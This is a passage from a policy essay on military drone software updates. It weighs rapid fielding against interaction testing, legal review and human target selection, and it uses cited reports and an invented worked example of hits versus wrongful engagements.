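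A force can also set a minimum version and withdraw every weapon running an older one. With two versions in service instead of six, there are three pairings, one of them mixed. Testing each pairing against four enemy configurations takes 12 cases instead of 84. Each release then adds eight new cases, or 160 trials at 20 per case, which a team could manage in two weeks with a simulator and some flights.

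Requiring a minimum software version hurts units that can't update. If drones won't arm once their version expires, a surrounded platoon may lose its only weapon against tanks. It would be better to disable only the functions that depend on other systems and let the pilot keep flying the drone by hand. The requirement also causes problems where an older release works better against the local jammers, as the Russian radio programmers have apparently found in some areas.

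### Keeping incompatible weapons apart

Separation works even when nobody knows which versions are incompatible. A brigade can give each version its own area, or stop its battery from engaging drones for 20 minutes while the brigade's own drones return. The Defense Science Board recommended safe return corridors for aircraft for the same reason.

A corridor protects aircraft only if its planners know where the weapons are. The Tornado followed the published speeds and heights for returning to base, but the inquiry found that it might have flown another route if the procedures had accounted for the Patriot batteries. A drone that loses satellite navigation can drift out of its area, and an enemy who notices the pattern can send drones through during the 20 minutes. Separation also prevents weapons from helping each other, so it is better as a temporary measure than as a permanent substitute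 for testing.

### Interfaces that keep their meaning

Developers can make mixed versions safer by adding new message fields without changing the old ones. Mode 5 equipment follows this rule by remaining compatible with Mode 4. Developers can also reduce the risk by never giving an old code a new meaning, which was Knight Capital's mistake with its flag. If an update has to break the old format, the drone can support both formats until no system in service uses the old one.

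Two software versions can use the same message format but calculate the values in it differently. In the 1991 Patriot, both parts of the program apparently used time in seconds but calculated it differently. The interface document should specify how each value is calculated, how old it may be and what a receiver should do if it is missing. These rules don't cover behavior outside the messages, such as a drone's sudden dive.

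### Knowing which versions will meet

If records show that a sector has three versions and faces one enemy configuration, testers have six cases to cover before an operation there, instead of the 84 they must assume without records. The records must cover each weapon's whole configuration, including its friendly-signature list, and be recent. The Air Force allows 72 hours to report a newly loaded file, which would be a fifth of a two-week cycle.

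Large joint tests alone are too infrequent to keep up with software releases. After the 2013 test, DOT&E recommended that every Mode 5 platform that had missed it join a later one, but expected the next in fiscal 2017 or 2018. A drone force with a two-week release cycle would release about 100 versions in four years. It would do better to simulate the combinations of versions in its records after each release, then flight-test the few that look worst.

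Records and separation are the best first steps because they need no new software on the weapons. Within a day, a brigade can write the software version on each crate and move its oldest drones away from the neighboring unit's battery.

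## Whether faster fielding costs confidence in how weapons interact

A brigade can label its crates by software version in a day, but testing how several versions behave together takes range time, simulators and skilled people. Officials, testers and lawyers disagree about how much of this testing a force should finish before it releases an update.

### Officials and developers who put speed first

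In an AI strategy memorandum issued on 9 January, Hegseth described military AI as a race and told the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026). The memorandum doesn't define "alignment", which in AI research usually means that a system does what its makers intend. The memorandum also covers office software, so the quoted sentence doesn't establish how much testing a drone needs.

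The memorandum's wording on testing is ambiguous. It orders officials to eliminate "blockers to" a list that includes data sharing, test and evaluation, and contracting. Read literally, this would remove obstacles to testing. But the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which implies that testing is one of the obstacles. Hegseth's speech that month, quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, has the same ambiguity.

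A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive any requirement that isn't set by law. The law requires the first operational test of a major weapon, so the board can't waive it, but it could waive much of the re-testing after updates.

The best argument for speed is that an untested update replaces a weapon that is already outdated. If new jamming has made a drone nearly useless, each week of testing leaves soldiers without an effective one. The memorandum accordingly proposes measuring success by "pushing updates faster than the enemy can adapt".

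Some officials also think performance in combat is better evidence than a test report. The leaders of Project Agincourt wrote in their October letter, quoted by MeriTalk, that new systems "will not be declared ready on paper" and that commanders must be able to use them in combat. The war in Ukraine gives this view some support. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) reports that well-funded American technologies struggled there at first, and that some firms succeeded after developing and testing their drones on the battlefield. More weeks on an American range would probably have helped them less, because no range had the Russian jammers.

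### Former test officials and oversight groups

Douglas Schmidt and Nickolas Guertin each ran the Pentagon's operational test office before the staff cuts of 2025. In *The Pentagon's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma* (2025), they argue that a polished demonstration or a contractor's report can make a weapon look ready, and that independent tests have repeatedly exposed critical flaws that others missed. They also think cutting tests can slow adoption, because commanders hesitate to rely on a weapon whose limits they don't know. Steckler, who wants the military to adopt AI faster, gives a similar warning.

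Their argument is particularly strong for how weapons interact. *The Pentagon's Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma*, which Schmidt and Guertin (2026) wrote with the software engineer John Robert, describes drones and sensors that pass their own laboratory tests and reach troops before anyone knows whether they work together. Program offices sometimes protect their own budget and schedule by accepting a higher risk of failure in operations, especially where one system has to work with another. Large joint exercises could find these failures, but they are expensive and officials often cut them. Someone outside the programs has to insist on these exercises, since no developer is responsible for making all the systems work together.

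Slower fielding doesn't automatically increase confidence in how weapons interact. If a drone's developer gets an extra month and spends it testing the drone alone, nobody learns how a friendly air-defense battery will respond to it.

Oversight groups also argue against the cuts to the test office. POGO's *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk* notes that Congress created the office partly because of the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun's embarrassing test failures. Stimson Center's *Gutting Military Testing Office May Be the Deadliest Move Yet* predicts that the money wasted on faulty weapons will eventually far exceed the savings.

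However, independent testing has a mixed record. Air & Space Forces Magazine cites the KC-46 refueling aircraft's camera system, which needed a substantial redesign, as the kind of problem the testing office is supposed to prevent. But that problem arose while the office still had its full staff. In the same article, Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, calls the office valuable but "burdensome" and says scaling it back might make some sense.

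It is also unclear how much time the cuts will save. GAO found that programs often blame their delays on problems discovered in testing, when the programs had rested on unrealistic assumptions from the start. A program that skips a test still has the problems the test would have found. GAO also criticizes traditional testing, because tests at the end of development do little to help engineers deliver a working weapon sooner.

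### Testing continuously

Many test engineers think that a force can field updates quickly without giving up test evidence if it tests throughout a weapon's life instead of at a few large events. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the Air Force, makes an early and thorough version of this argument. It found no clear line between developmental and operational tests for AI, and said that continuous updates need continuous testing. It also recommended adding instruments to fielded systems to record how their performance changes. The Defense Science Board (2024) likewise called for continuous testing and continuous threat assessment.

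Later proposals aimed to make this practical. CNAS (2024) recommended that test plans cover rollback and failsafe modes, especially for high-risk lethal autonomous weapons. Its 2025 report on AI testing suggested adapting range safety rules to uncrewed systems because a crash with nobody aboard poses a different risk to life. This change could allow more flights in a day. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* proposed shared tasks and metrics so that testers can compare models and track them over time.

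Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, suggests moving some testing to the front by giving units their own qualified AI testers. He says in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics* that sending every update back to a central facility won't work "in the heat of war". Local testing suits interaction testing well, because a tester in a brigade can fly the new drone past that brigade's own battery with both running their current software. Staff at a central laboratory may not know which versions those are.

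Continuous testing depends partly on a simulator that people can trust, which is hard to build. The developers of the F-35's Joint Simulation Environment underestimated the difficulty on their first attempt and had to start again. According to Schmidt and Guertin, the simulator became operational only after the manufacturer had built more than 1,000 aircraft, so the faults it helped find cost more to fix. The January memorandum funds a useful project, Ender's Foundry, to speed up the development of simulations.

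The other is data from weapons in use. In *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, Daniels (2026) advises the American military to presume that most future operations will have poor connectivity or none. Such conditions would worsen the problem of missing records from one-way drones.

Schmidt and Guertin also support continuous testing and would let frontline units try new software in a "controlled and reversible way". If a weapon attacks an ambulance during such a trial, restoring the old software will not undo the attack.

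### Changes that should wait for a review

Legal and humanitarian critics, such as the International Committee of the Red Cross with its broad reading of Article 36, focus on the people near the target. A bus passenger, for example, gains nothing from additional hits and has no say in software releases. On this view, some changes, such as adding a new type of vehicle to a drone's target list, need a review before release even if they would greatly increase the number of hits.

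American policy has moved the other way. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) notes that the presidential memorandum of June 2026 kept the language on human accountability but dropped its predecessor's requirements for several layers of review before deployment. The memorandum assumes that safety work can run in parallel with adoption. This is reasonable for a change whose faults would only cause missed targets, but if the first flight could kill a bus passenger, the review needs to finish before that flight.

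But delay can also endanger bystanders. CSIS reports that crews with autonomous navigation often need only one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. The roughly seven extra drones would have come down elsewhere, some with live warheads. A reviewer who holds back a more accurate update should therefore also count the harm the old version does.

### An invented example with hits and wrongful engagements

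The numbers in this example are invented. New jamming has reduced a drone's hit rate to 20%. An update will raise it to 50% if it works, but there is a 10% chance that it is defective, in which case the drone will hit only 5% of the time. The expected hit rate after the update is

$$0.9 \times 50\% + 0.1 \times 5\% = 45.5\%$$

Over 100 sorties, that is about 45 hits instead of 20, so on effectiveness alone the commander should update.

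A test before release would justify only a short delay. If the test always detects the defect and the commander then keeps the old version, the expected hit rate after the test rises to 47%, a gain of 1.5 percentage points. But while the test is running, crews keep flying the version that hits 20% of the time. If the next update is due in two weeks and crews fly the same number of sorties each day, the test has to take less than about 19 hours to be worthwhile. Crews would also notice a 5% hit rate within days and go back to the old version, so the true limit is shorter.

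Now suppose that the update may also cause wrongful engagements, meaning attacks on civilians or friendly forces, and that the commander considers one of these as bad as losing 100 hits. The update gains 25.5 percentage points, or 0.255 hits per sortie. An added rate of wrongful engagements of

$$0.255 / 100 = 0.00255 \approx 0.26\%$$

cancels the whole gain. That is about one in every 390 sorties. To exclude such a rate with 95% confidence, the force needs roughly 1,200 sorties without a wrongful engagement. The answer depends heavily on how the commander weighs the harm.

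| One wrongful engagement outweighs | Added rate that cancels the gain | Failure-free sorties needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hits | 2.6% | About 120 |
| 100 hits | 0.26% | About 1,200 |
| 1,000 hits | 0.026% | About 11,700 |

A drone model that flies 45 sorties a day, as in the earlier canary example, would take almost four weeks to fly 1,200. A force on a two-week cycle would have replaced the version being flown by then.

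Officials who put speed first are therefore right about hits in this example, and the testers are right that nobody can show in the time available that the update is safe enough. Testing cannot determine the exchange rate of 100 hits, and many legal critics would refuse to set one. The example also assumes that crews are in combat, whereas a unit that flies no combat sorties this month loses no hits by testing for a month. The memorandum nevertheless tells officials to approach such tradeoffs as if they were at war. Steckler warns that a military may run out of time if it waits for a major war before changing, which is also a reason to build simulators and test teams now.

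### Whether combat records reveal rare harms

If combat records reliably showed wrongful engagements, a force could release the update first and collect its 1,200 sorties in use, accepting whatever harm occurred before it noticed a problem. Published records mostly give success rates instead. *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, an article published by the US Army War College, reports that by mid-2024 Russia claimed a hit rate of 77.7% for its Lancet drones against Ukrainian artillery, radars and launchers. Neither this figure nor the Ukrainian success rates described earlier separate the failures that landed in a field from any that struck the wrong vehicle.

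The January memorandum could make this worse in the United States. It calls for metrics on deployment speed, cycle time, usage and mission impact, and says future funding will depend mainly on usage and mission impact. Officials could count wrongful engagements under "mission impact", but the memorandum doesn't tell them to. A program manager who reads it would reasonably conclude that slow updates threaten her budget more than wrongful engagements do.

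Combat reveals rare harm when the victims can report it. Investigators learned a great deal from the Tornado and Gettysburg cases because the aircraft belonged to allies or to the same navy, so combat records are much better evidence about fratricide than about harm to civilians behind enemy lines. If only half of all wrongful engagements come to light, the number of failure-free sorties needed rises from 1,200 to about 2,400.

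### Whether enemy change makes old tests worthless anyway

A long test seems pointless if the enemy will defeat this month's software by next month. Good evidence supports this for hit rates. CSIS found that recognition models need constant updates with real-world data as the enemy improves its evasion. Steckler describes plywood decoys, cloaks that hide soldiers from thermal cameras, and US Marines who fooled an AI camera by hiding in cardboard boxes. Even Schmidt and Guertin concede that no test fully anticipates a clever opponent.

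Evidence about harm should last longer, because ambulance crews and friendly radar operators aren't trying to fool the drone. A test in which the drone ignored 300 tractors is still informative after the enemy changes its jamming frequency. The test becomes doubtful mostly when the owner responds, for example by retraining the model or adding an evasive maneuver.

Civilian developers have seen this happen. Steckler reports that when researchers trained autonomous vehicles on crash data, the vehicles learned to swerve so aggressively that they caused more crashes. Fixing one behavior had damaged another that depended on nearby drivers. Rapid enemy change therefore justifies shortening hit-rate trials, but not skipping regression tests with buses, tractors and the neighboring unit's battery. The results of those regression tests expire when the neighboring unit updates its own software.

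### Whether human target selection contains the damage

A person who chooses each target can prevent many of a model's mistakes. Steckler writes that all unmanned systems in Ukraine still need at least one human pilot, although reports on Russia's V2U suggest an exception. CSIS says Ukrainian operators can override autonomous functions. If a retrained model labels a tractor as a tank, a pilot who sees it clearly can choose another target.

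The protection weakens with distance. According to CSIS, drones can now lock on from an average of 1 km in combat, and up to 2 km in the best conditions. A drone travelling at 40 metres per second would therefore fly for 25 to 50 seconds after the target is chosen, possibly with no link to its operator. Crews can also learn to operate the autonomous features in as little as 30 minutes. This helps an army short of pilots, but gives crews little time to learn where the software fails.

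Human review also weakens as the number of targets grows. An official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, cited by Steckler, said that computer vision had raised the number of targets the American military could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding the language model Claude raised it to 5,000. Unless the number of reviewers grew as fast, each target now gets less human attention. The number of errors reviewers catch is not public. In 2023 the National Academies found that the Air Force had no standard process for measuring how well people and AI systems perform together.

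Having a human select targets protects least against problems in how weapons interact. In the Tornado and Gettysburg cases, people decided to fire based on wrong or incomplete information from their equipment. In the earlier example of the drone that dives whenever a radar locks on to it, a pilot could correctly choose a lawful target, but the software would still make the drone dive, and the friendly battery would see a diving, accelerating aircraft.
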